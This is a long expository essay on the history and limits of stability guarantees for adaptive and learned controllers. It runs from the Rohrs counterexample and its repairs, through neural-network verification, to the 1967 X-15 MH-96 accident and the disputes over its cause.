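The other simulations are more worrying because they don't require an odd command. Rohrs and colleagues held the command constant at 2 and added a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t to the output. The output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but k_y drifted upwards for several minutes until the controller became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect. They called it "most disconcerting" that, with a constant command, none of the systems they analysed could stop this drift at any frequency they tried. Filtering the signals did not solve the problem.

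They also found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. The run at 8 radians per second lasted about nine minutes. With a disturbance a tenth as large, the controller would take about 15 hours to become unstable, and with one a hundredth as large, about two months. An engineer who tested the controller for a week under the smallest disturbance would find nothing wrong with its output.

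Some of the early numbers were wrong. Rohrs had reported instability with disturbances of a few millionths. In a draft with the same title as the final paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thanked Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic for finding errors in the earlier simulations. The corrected runs used disturbances between 0.1 and 3. The drift was real, but producing it in a short simulation took much larger disturbances than Rohrs had first reported.

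The conclusions became milder too. The thesis concluded that engineers could not use any of the algorithms with confidence, because instability would set in "with a high probability". The 1983 draft said they "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods without a fix for the problem. In the 1985 version, Rohrs and colleagues allowed their use where engineers could guarantee stability, perhaps by switching to "known stable backup controllers" or using other "safety nets". Engineers later built and flew backups of this kind.

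The main simulations were the same in the draft and the final paper. But by 1985 other researchers had shown that suitable inputs might prevent some of the failures, and the final version discusses their work. It also says that research is needed on how the adaptive systems already in use differ from the theoretical ones. The milder conclusion seems right to me, since the simulations couldn't show how likely failure was.

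### Åström's reply

The journal printed a commentary by Karl Åström directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He accepted that the simulated controllers failed, but thought infinite gain was only part of the explanation. He believed the main problem was that a constant command carries too little information to identify two parameters.

Some arithmetic shows what he meant. When everything is at rest, the plant 2/(s + 1) gives y = 2u, and the reference model requires y = r. Putting these into the controller's equation gives k_r − k_y = 1/2. The pairs (1.5, 1), (10.5, 10) and (20.5, 20) all satisfy this, so with a constant command they all give zero error at rest. Only the first also matches the model when the command changes, and in the last, k_y exceeds the stability limit of about 17. Data from a constant command do not determine which pair is right, so a disturbance can push the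 gains along this line until the loop becomes unstable.

A signal is *persistently exciting* if it keeps varying in enough independent ways to determine all the parameters. A constant can determine one parameter, and a sine wave can determine two. Åström argued that a sine-wave command would prevent the failure if its frequency was low enough and its amplitude large enough to outweigh the disturbances. Engineers who cannot choose the command can monitor the excitation and, when it is poor, add a probing signal or switch off the adaptation. Åström wrote that several practical systems already did something like this, and he called it the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

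Åström ended by thanking Rohrs for "sticking your neck out as a young Ph.D." and challenging "the adaptive establishment". Åström belonged to that establishment, and his own regulator was among the algorithms Rohrs had attacked. The exchange is hard to explain as a profession defending its standing against outsiders.

Persistent excitation is not enough, however. The command at 16.1 radians per second was persistently exciting by the usual definition, and it caused the fastest failure. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, found that when adaptation is slow, signal energy helps at frequencies where the loop lags by less than 90 degrees and does harm where the lag is between 90 and 270 degrees. If the harmful part dominates, the parameters drift away however slowly the controller adapts.

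For the Rohrs plant with its starting gains, the dividing line is at about 4 radians per second. The run at 8 radians per second was stable even though it was above that line. This is consistent with the criterion, which describes behavior only near one setting of the gains. Gains that drift away from that setting may settle somewhere else.

### The repairs and what they cost

In the 1980s researchers found several ways to prevent drift, and each has a price.

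A *dead zone* stops the adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a threshold. To choose the threshold, the designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances will be. If they are larger than expected, the drift can start again, and if they are smaller, the controller leaves errors it could have removed.

*Leakage* pulls each parameter back towards zero. For the plant x' = x + u with u = −kx, it changes the earlier rule k' = x² to k' = x² − σk. With σ = 0.01, the loop settles only when k = 1 and x² = 0.01, so an error of 0.1 remains even without a disturbance. The error can also shrink and then grow again before the loop settles. If k starts high, x becomes tiny and k leaks away until it is below 1, and then x grows until the x² term pushes k back above 1. Machine-learning engineers do something similar, called regularisation, when they penalise large weights in a neural network.

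*Projection* keeps the parameters inside a range the designer chooses. In the Rohrs example, a limit of 10 on k_y would stop the slow drift well short of 17. But the designer can calculate the 17 figure only by knowing the unmodeled part of the plant, so in practice they need at least a rough idea of what their model leaves out. The range also has to contain a good setting for every condition the plant will meet, and a narrow range leaves less for adaptation to do. Even limits that are safe for a fixed controller are not always enough, since the loop in the first Rohrs simulation failed while its gains were within them.

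Persistent excitation improves the data without changing the adaptation law. For a plant whose state the controller can measure, Annaswamy and Fradkov give the condition that the level of excitation must exceed the largest disturbance multiplied by a constant that depends on the design. The drawback is that someone has to keep shaking the plant, which would be uncomfortable for passengers on an airliner. Too little excitation can cause bursts, in which the gain drifts until the loop is on the edge of instability and the output begins to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, the gain recovers, and after a calm period the drift begins again.

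These repairs also changed what a stability proof was about. The older theorems assumed an ideal plant and concluded that the error would vanish. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) distinguishes five ways in which unmodeled dynamics and disturbances can cause instability, and gives conditions that exclude all five for one class of plant. Its more modest conclusion is that if the loop starts inside a certain region, everything stays bounded and the error shrinks to a small remainder. The size of the region depends on how fast the unmodeled dynamics are, and it is large if they are very fast. This result is more useful than the older one to someone who has to approve a controller, because an engineer can at least try to check the conditions on a real plant.

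### From a counterexample to a failure rate

Rohrs needed only one clear example to refute the inference that a controller that is stable in theory will be stable on a real plant. The stability theorems themselves still held, because they had never covered his plant.

The example does not show how often such a controller would fail. Rohrs and colleagues chose the frequency at which the lag was exactly 180 degrees, and they say they made the oscillation large so that the instability would appear in a reasonable simulation time. An aircraft might encounter such a signal every day or never. The success of adaptive controllers in some real plants does not contradict the example, since by Åström's account several of those systems had protections that the theoretical algorithms lacked.

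Twenty years later, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) described the Rohrs counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. But Anderson thought practitioners had good reason to distrust the technology, because several approaches had unexpectedly become unstable for reasons that were not immediately apparent. He wanted to restore confidence by explaining each failure and giving a remedy.

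Some practitioners still had reason to be distrustful in 2005, long after the repairs. The repairs answered the objection only for engineers who could bound their disturbances and unmodeled dynamics. To estimate a failure rate as well, those engineers would have needed records of the commands and disturbances that a particular plant receives in service.

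## What can be proved about neural-network and Gaussian-process controllers

A neural-network or Gaussian-process controller has to learn a whole unknown function, while the adaptive controllers that Rohrs attacked had to learn a few unknown numbers. Learning a function makes stability harder to prove. According to *Neural Networks Compensation of Systems with Multi-segment Piecewise Linear Nonlinearities* (2021), most uses of neural networks in feedback control came without a stability proof. The existing proofs almost always rely on the fact that a large enough network can approximate any smooth function.

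Since the 1990s, researchers have proved results about networks that keep learning in operation, controllers that use the error bands of a Gaussian process, and networks that no longer change after training and that a computer can check exhaustively. These results all depend on assumptions that someone has to justify for the real plant.

### Bounded error while a network learns

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the 1990s as a busy period for neural control of nonlinear plants and cite Sanner and Slotine (1992) and Polycarpou (1996), among others. Sanner and Slotine used networks of bell-shaped Gaussian functions. Frank Lewis and colleagues published neural controllers for robots "with guaranteed tracking performance".

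The basic argument works on the plant x' = f(x) + u, where the designer does not know the function f. Suppose that for every x between −r and r,

f(x) = w·φ(x) + an error no larger than ε.

Here φ(x) is a list of fixed bell-shaped functions, w is the list of ideal weights, and w·φ(x) adds up the functions multiplied by their weights. Nobody knows w, so the controller uses its current estimate ŵ to cancel f, and adds ordinary feedback:

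u = −ŵ·φ(x) − 2x.

Let the weights change at the rate ŵ' = γxφ(x), where γ sets the speed of learning, and take V = x²/2 + |w − ŵ|²/(2γ). The unknown weights cancel, just as the unknown gain did in the Lyapunov designs of the 1960s, and leave

V' ≤ −|x|(2|x| − ε).

V therefore falls whenever x is more than ε/2 from zero. Within that band, V can rise and the weights can drift like the gains in Rohrs's simulations, so the designer still needs one of the repairs from the 1980s. With a dead zone as wide as the band, x ends up in the band or very close to it. *Control for a class of nonlinear systems with a time-varying structure* proves a result of this type for a broader class of plants, showing that all signals stay bounded and the state converges to a "residual set" around the target.

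The range from −r to r is a bigger problem. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) points out that the approximation theorem holds only on a closed and bounded region. The designer has to prove that the plant never leaves this region, but can rely on the network's accuracy in that proof only while the plant is inside it. A condition on the initial values avoids this circularity. If the plant starts outside the band, x stays between −r and r as long as x² + |w − ŵ|²/γ is initially less than r².

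Suppose r is 2, the plant starts at x = 1, and the initial weights are wrong by 3 in total. With γ = 1 the sum is 10, which is more than 4, so the proof does not apply. Raising γ to 4 reduces the sum to 3.25, and the proof then applies. *Memory Augmented Neural Network Adaptive Controller for Strict Feedback Nonlinear Systems* (2019) has a similar condition for more complicated plants. The state and the weight errors must start inside a certain region, and the feedback gain must be large enough.

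An engineer can't check this condition directly, because the initial weight error depends on the ideal weights. Increasing γ to speed up learning makes the theorem's condition easier to meet, but it can also make the real plant less stable, which is an old problem. Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh (2022), in *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems*, warn that aggressive learning can push actuators to their limits and excite unmodeled dynamics.

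Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, list other assumptions behind the basic method: the controller measures every state variable, and the unknown part of the plant depends only on the state. A gust violates the second assumption because it depends on the weather, not on the aircraft's state. Later designs relax these assumptions by adding estimators for unmeasured states and disturbances.

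Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem often gives no useful number. It proves that a network with a small ε exists, but it doesn't give the size of the network needed for a particular aircraft. An engineer who has to keep the pitch angle within two degrees needs to know the value of ε.

### Gaussian processes and their error bounds

A Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and under suitable assumptions

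|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

for some constant β. Take the same plant with u = −μ(x) − 2x. This is a simple case of feedback linearization, in which the controller cancels an estimate of the plant's own behaviour. *Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning* (2019) studies a version that adds data during operation when a trigger condition calls for it.

The closed loop is x' = f(x) − μ(x) − 2x. If the model error |f(x) − μ(x)| is at most ε = βσ, then V = x²/2 falls whenever |x| is greater than ε/2, so the state settles within ε/2 of zero. Near the data, β = 3 and σ = 0.05 give ε = 0.15, so the state settles within 0.075 of zero. Away from the data, σ might be 1, and the state is then only guaranteed to settle within 1.5.

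Suppose σ is 0.05 up to a distance of 1 from zero and jumps to 1 beyond it. A plant that starts within that distance ends up within 0.075 of zero. One that starts at 1.2 may never come back, because the unknown part of f could push it outwards at a rate of 3 while the feedback pulls it back at 2.4. Raising the feedback gain from 2 to 10 would let the feedback match a push of 3 at a distance of 0.3 instead of 1.5, but lags in a real plant limit how high the gain can go.

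The value of β depends on an assumption about f. Each Gaussian process has a norm, a measure of complexity that is large for functions that vary faster than the process assumes. If the measurements contain no noise and the norm of f is at most B, the bound holds everywhere with β = B. If the measurements are noisy, β has to be larger, and the bound holds only with a stated probability.

Data can show that B is too small, since the true function f must be at least as complex as the simplest function that fits the measurements, but data alone can't show that B is large enough, because f might have a narrow bump between two measurements.

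For example, suppose an engineer measures f at x = 0, 1 and 2 and gets zero each time. A standard Gaussian process with a length scale of 2, which assumes that f changes slowly over that distance, then predicts zero everywhere, with a standard deviation of less than 0.02 between the measurements. With β = 3, the plant should settle within about 0.03 of zero. But if f is actually sin(πx), which is also zero at all three points, the closed loop is x' = sin(πx) − 2x, and a plant starting at x = 1 settles at 0.5. A correct β would have been at least 54.

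One more measurement at 0.5 would have exposed this mistake, but not a narrower bump elsewhere. In practice the assumption has to come from knowledge of the plant. When physics supplies that knowledge, as it often does, the guarantee is reasonable.

### Safe exploration and predictive control

The error bound also helps with Feldbaum's conflict between probing a plant and keeping it safe. The algorithm in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) starts with a controller that works in a small region. It uses the Gaussian process to find the states where a given Lyapunov function is sure to decrease, even if the model is as wrong as the bound allows. It then picks an informative experiment that can't take the plant out of the safe region, adds the measurement to the data, improves the controller and recalculates the region.

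The estimated region lies inside the true one as long as the error bound holds. In a simulation, the algorithm improved a neural-network controller for an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its pivot, without letting the rod fall. To guarantee that exploration makes progress, Berkenkamp and colleagues need more assumptions about the model and about which states the plant can reach. They also check the states on a grid. With 100 values for each variable, a plant with two state variables needs 10,000 checks and one with six needs a trillion.

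Predictive controllers use the bound differently. At every step, the computer plans several actions ahead, applies the first one and then plans again. If one step adds a model error of at most ε and multiplies any earlier error by at most L, the gap e between the plan and reality obeys

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε.

With ε = 0.05 and L = 1.2, the gap can reach 0.37 after five steps and 1.3 after ten. A planner therefore could not guarantee, ten steps ahead, that a car will stay within one metre of the centre of its lane. If the plan includes feedback that reduces L to 0.8, the gap never exceeds 0.25. Much of the work in designing such a controller is keeping the safety allowance small enough that the car can still move.

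### Learned Lyapunov functions

If the controller stops learning before it goes into use, a computer can search for a Lyapunov function and then check it. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) did this with two programs. A learner adjusts the controller and a small neural network V, the candidate Lyapunov function, to reduce a penalty that applies wherever V is negative away from the target or fails to decrease. A falsifier searches the whole region for a state where either happens. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and tries again. If no such state exists, the controller and V pass the check.

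The falsifier is dReal, a solver for nonlinear equations and inequalities over the real numbers. It may report a near-violation as a violation, which only gives the learner an extra training point, but it never misses an actual violation. Sampling can't guarantee this, because a function that meets the conditions at 500 sampled states may still violate them between those states.

Chang and colleagues' main results were for four simulated plants. Their table of run times gives no unit, though seconds seem likely:

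| Plant | State variables | Learning time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |

They report certified regions three to six times larger than those of the linear-quadratic regulator. For the pendulum, they tested a region from an older method based on polynomials, and many simulated paths that started inside that region left it. A certified region can be smaller than the true one, as *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) notes, so failing to find a certificate does not show that a controller is unstable.

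These results had limits. The checks left out a small ball around the target, because V changes so little there that numerical errors matter. For the two hardest plants, the team also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver. The controllers were almost always linear, so *Neural Lyapunov Control* showed that a neural network, V, could help prove properties of mostly conventional controllers.

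*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used neural networks for both the controller and the Lyapunov function. Most guarantees still required the controller to receive the whole state, and *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) extended them to controllers that receive only some measurements. Shi (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, brought the check that follows training into the training itself. On a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, this cut the checking time by a factor of more than 11 and certified a region 164 times larger than the previous best method did.

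### Exhaustive checks on a collision-avoidance network

A solver can also check a network without equations for the plant, if an engineer can write down what the outputs should be for a range of inputs. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small neural networks that reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

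Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we know which ReLUs are passing numbers on, the rest is linear arithmetic and easy to check. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 possible combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that considers both cases for a ReLU only when it has to. Settling about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

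They proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in a specified range of situations. This took almost eight hours for one version of the property and three and a half for another. A property about distant, slower aircraft took 394,517 seconds (more than four and a half days) to prove for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. In another case, the solver found an input for which a network disagreed with the original table. The developers had already seen signs of this fault in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

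Earlier tests of the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every point in a continuous range. Reluplex can check the whole range, although Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors could in principle make a proof wrong, because it uses floating-point arithmetic.

Katz and colleagues also did not prove that the aircraft avoid each other. The checks cover the network's advice for one situation at a time, not what happens when an aircraft follows the advice, the situation changes and the network gives new advice. Proving avoidance would require analyzing the closed loop, which they left for later.

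### The largest systems in 2025 and 2026

Solvers have become much faster since then. An annual competition lets their developers compare them on the same problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. Three of those tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. All three ran on graphics processors, so some of the improvement comes from better hardware.

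The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool proved all 18 properties in the set, but each property concerned only whether small changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph could change the label. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also gives guaranteed bounds for single attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights.

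A stability proof has to cover a whole region of states, and the systems involved are far smaller. The competition's two sets of control certificates involve plants with two to six state variables and networks with at most about 4,000 weights. The best tools solved both sets completely. Work from late 2026 often uses plants in the same range. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) tests its method on an inverted pendulum and a path-following vehicle, as Chang and colleagues had done. Even a rigid aircraft has 12 state variables, and modelling its engines, actuators or bending wings adds more.

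There are theoretical reasons for the gap. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, proved that checking a Lyapunov function of the common ReLU type is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the computation needed for its checks rises rapidly with the number of state variables. Particular cases can still be easy, as ACAS Xu turned out to be, so these results don't set a fixed limit on size.

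The solvers can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, one tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, and another gave 58. The winner gave one such answer and the runner-up gave none, although the runner-up's developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

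### Whether the doubt has only moved to the plant model

A sceptical engineer could accept every one of these proofs and still object that they move the doubt from the controller to the model of the plant. Chang and colleagues assume that they know the plant's equations. In *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024), the plant is itself a fixed neural network. One of the control problems in the 2026 competition uses a network trained to imitate a quadrotor, so even a flawless proof about that problem covers only the network, not the quadrotor itself.

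Proofs for conventional controllers have the same limitation, so it can't be a reason to reject only the learned ones. Moving the doubt from the controller to the plant model can also be useful, because engineers know how to measure a wing's lift or a motor's delay and compare it with an equation, but they have no good way to guess what a network does between its test points. This defence is much weaker if the plant model is also a network, because engineers then have the same problem with the model.

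A better reply is to make the proof allow for error in the model. If the plant x' = x + u with u = −3x has an extra unknown term no larger than half of |x|, V = x²/2 still falls at a rate of at least 1.5x², compared with 2x² without that term. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* does this for nonlinear plants with disturbances whose size has a known limit at each state, and tests it in simulation on six systems. One can also start from data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to certify a learned controller for a simulated iron ball held in the air by a magnet, a plant with three state variables.

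This reply works for a wrong mass or a steady gust, but less well for the unmodeled dynamics that caused the adaptive controllers to fail in 1982. If a valve is slow, the difference between the commanded action and the one the plant receives depends on earlier commands. The plant can pass through the same state twice with a different error each time, so a limit that depends only on the state will usually miss the problem. The designer can add the valve to the model, but that adds state variables, which greatly increase the computation the solvers need.

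### How far this meets the demand for a proof

Engineers can now prove stability, as critics in the 1990s wanted, for a frozen controller on a small plant with reliable equations. For a network that learns in operation, they can prove that the error stays bounded, but the proof requires conditions on the starting weights that nobody can measure. For a Gaussian process, they can calculate a numerical error bound, which is only as reliable as the smoothness assumption behind it. Stability proofs for neural controllers existed by 2000, but an engineer could still reasonably say that none applied to a particular aircraft. It is therefore hard to tell from the theorems alone whether continued resistance was stubbornness or good judgement.

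These proofs don't cover some failures, however large the solvers become. Most of the proofs assume that the controller receives the plant's true state. In the Gaussian-process example, the state settles within 0.075 of zero, but if f and μ are both close to zero and the sensor reads 0.2 too high, the plant comes to rest at about −0.2. Proofs for controllers with partial measurements handle some such errors, as long as someone can write down how the sensor behaves.

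Checking a controller that relies on a camera is very hard. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from images of the taxiway. To make the check possible, the designers added a second network that generates the controller's input image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. Their results hold for the generated images, but a real camera can produce images that the generator never would, for example when there is a puddle on the tarmac.

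The property being verified can also be wrong. A stable autopilot can hold an aircraft level at an altitude too low to clear the next ridge. Katz and colleagues had a milder case with the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. The team decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even if that advice was to turn. The team needed to understand collision avoidance to see that the fault was in the rule, and verifying general AI systems would require people who could make the same judgement about far less well-defined tasks.

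## The 1967 X-15 accident and how it was explained

The best-known failure of an adaptive controller happened 15 years before Rohrs's simulations. On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft broke up in flight over the desert, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Engineers have disagreed ever since about whether the adaptation was to blame.

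### How the MH-96 set its gain

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet (14 km) and released it. The pilot fired the rocket, coasted to the top of the climb, often above nearly all of the atmosphere, and glided down to land on a dry lake. NASA and the Air Force flew three of these aircraft. Two had conventional controllers, whose gains changed only if the pilot changed them. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive controller that Honeywell had developed for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a spaceplane cancelled in 1963.

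One fixed gain could not suit the whole flight equally well, because the tail surfaces that steer the aircraft become more effective as the pressure of the oncoming air rises. NASA (2015) describes a descent in which that pressure rose from almost nothing to 1,500 pounds per square foot, about 70 per cent of atmospheric pressure at sea level, in less than 15 seconds. If the surfaces become ten times as effective, the gain has to fall to a tenth for the aircraft to respond as before.

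The MH-96 set its gain by keeping the control loop close to instability. Milton Thompson, who had flown the X-15, and his NASA colleague Welsh explained the method in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970). A filter picked out movements near the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate, and a circuit compared their size with a set level. Small motors turned the gain down when the movements were above that level and up when they were below it. The designers therefore didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. But the loop had almost no gain margin by design, whereas Åström and Murray recommend a factor of 2 to 5.

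Rohrs's counterexample does not explain the crash, because it applies to a different kind of algorithm. In the algorithms he criticized, an oscillation could raise the gains without limit, whereas the MH-96 lowered its gain when it detected one.

The MH-96 had two weaknesses. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could contain the frequency the filter was tuned to detect, and then the gain fell too low. Large, slow signals caused the opposite error, raising the gain too high. Suppose a circuit cannot pass anything above 15 units, and a slow signal is already at 20. If a ripple of 1 unit is added, the output stays at 15. The filter then receives no oscillation, and the motors keep turning the gain up.

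### The record before the accident

The MH-96 flew 65 times, including the last flight. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), only two lasting faults affected its performance, and the pilots noticed one of them. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers in thick air. They preferred it near the edge of the atmosphere, where one X-15 pilot called it "vastly superior", because its high gain stopped the aircraft's swinging before the heavy deceleration began.

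Some flights had gone less well. On the first flight, in December 1961, the pilot felt a vibration of about ten cycles per second through the stick and pedals, according to his notes, published on Aviations Militaires. It stopped when he switched the yaw axis (nose left and right) to a fixed gain. In 1962 Neil Armstrong strayed far from his planned course on the way down. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reports that an automatic mode for holding the aircraft's angle to the airflow was opposing his stick inputs. This was a fault of the autopilot functions rather than the changing gain.

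Two other flights more closely resembled the 1967 accident. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch (nose up and down) and roll, and they could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. In the case NASA describes, the pitch gain was at its maximum, far too high for the conditions, when the pilot made a fairly modest pitch command. The surfaces reached their speed limit, the pitch axis used all the available movement, and the pilot briefly could not control the roll. Engineers had seen the same kind of trouble on the ground simulator before the MH-96 flew.

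### The last flight

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline to the second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to spark. The sparking disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights indicated to Adams that a flight computer and some instruments were faulty, and later the pitch and roll dampers, which resist unwanted rotation, switched off. He restored the dampers within about five seconds.

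The noise also disrupted the automatic control of the small rocket jets that steer an X-15 above most of the atmosphere, and Adams could not see this happening. The MH-96 switched the jets on when its gain reached 90 per cent of the maximum, because a high gain meant that the tail surfaces were no longer working well, and switched them off when the gain fell to 60 per cent. Thompson and Welsh found that the noise repeatedly drove the gain down, which left the automatic jets off for nearly the whole time the aircraft needed them. Before the first flight, engineers had fixed a similar problem, in which a sharp movement of the stick switched the jets off, but their fix did not stop electrical noise from doing the same.

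The aircraft had begun to drift to the right after Adams rocked its wings for one of the experiments. Almost three minutes after launch, he took direct control of the jets with a separate left-hand stick. He seems to have misread an instrument with two display modes, and he turned the nose further from the direction of flight. A ground controller told him he was "a little bit high, Mike, but real good shape". Thirty-six seconds later, Adams reported a spin.

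Adams came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. During the spin the gains had risen to their maximum, because the large commands and fast rotation hid the small oscillation that should have lowered them. Seven seconds after the recovery, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed, so each full cycle took about a second and a half. Adams no longer had effective control of pitch or roll. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later. Orr, Statler and Barshi conclude in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014) that the accelerations had incapacitated him, and that he died in the break-up or when the wreckage hit the ground.

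### What the investigators blamed

According to Barshi and colleagues, the Air Force and NASA board that reported in January 1968 concentrated on what happened after Adams took direct control of the jets. The board recommended that the control room get a display of the aircraft's heading and that doctors screen future X-15 pilots for vertigo (Popular Science, *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*). *Breaking the Mishap Chain* (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, 2012), a NASA book on human factors, still lists the accident under "Physiological Factors".

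Thompson and Welsh used data recorded in flight, including the gain, the aircraft's attitude and the movement of a tail actuator. They did not think adaptation was the only cause, and wrote that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation. But they insisted that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was meant to cope with such practical compromises. This seems fair, at least for the loss of the jets, because electrical noise would not have lowered a fixed gain.

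Four decades later, the control theorists Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller based on a Lyapunov stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault. They concluded that with a modern design all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe.

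That conclusion goes much too far. In 1964 the X-15-3's engine shut down after 41 seconds and forced Thompson into an emergency landing, which no flight controller could have prevented. The reconstruction of the accident also has weaknesses. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript because, they wrote, no recorded flight data were available, but Thompson and Welsh had published plots of the data in 1970. The flight data show that noise lowered the gains and switched off the jets. They don't indicate that a tail surface lost most of its power, and the simulation's list of controls omits the jets. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one recovered before it broke up.

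The redesign may not address the final oscillation either. A longer article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), describes a controller that allows for a limit on how far the control surfaces can move, but in the dive the surfaces had reached the limit on how fast they could move.

NASA began its own review to reduce the risk to newer vehicles, using reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the MH-96 controller. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to the sparking experiment, which managers had not required anyone to test for flight conditions. They think ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by calling it off when the malfunctions appeared. They found no sign that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They blame the MH-96 for the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft,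 and say Adams would probably have prevented it by switching the MH-96 off when he took over the jets.

Two members of the review team, Orr and Dennehy, analysed the oscillation further in a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Aircraft*. They attributed it to the controller's filters, whose designers had not allowed for an actuator at its speed limit, and found that adaptation was not a cause. An actuator at that limit falls behind its commands, which adds lag to the loop, so a filter designed for an actuator that keeps up may no longer prevent an oscillation. On this account, the controller destroyed the aircraft through a mistake that engineers could also make in a fixed-gain controller.

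Thompson and Welsh described the same oscillation as a failure to bring the gain down. The 2017 paper has better evidence on this point because it combines the flight data with an analysis of the controller. Its finding does not contradict their account of the jets several minutes earlier in the flight. Adaptation could have helped the aircraft enter the spin without causing the oscillation that followed.

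### Whether the belief about adaptation mattered

Orr and Dennehy also say that specialists in adaptive control widely assumed for decades that adaptation had caused the crash, with very little published analysis to support this. The reception of the 2010 article fits their account, as the IEEE Control Systems Society gave it the *Control Systems Magazine* prize for outstanding paper in 2011. Popular accounts have been similar. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) says that the "adaptive flight control system caused the vehicle to begin oscillating". That is true of the MH-96 as a whole, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the adaptation was at fault.

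If this belief had led engineers to reject later adaptive controllers, part of their caution would have rested on a mistake. None of these works names a project that turned down an adaptive controller because of the crash. The X-15 program resumed flights in less than four months and made eight more. None of those flights used the MH-96, but the only aircraft that carried it had been destroyed.

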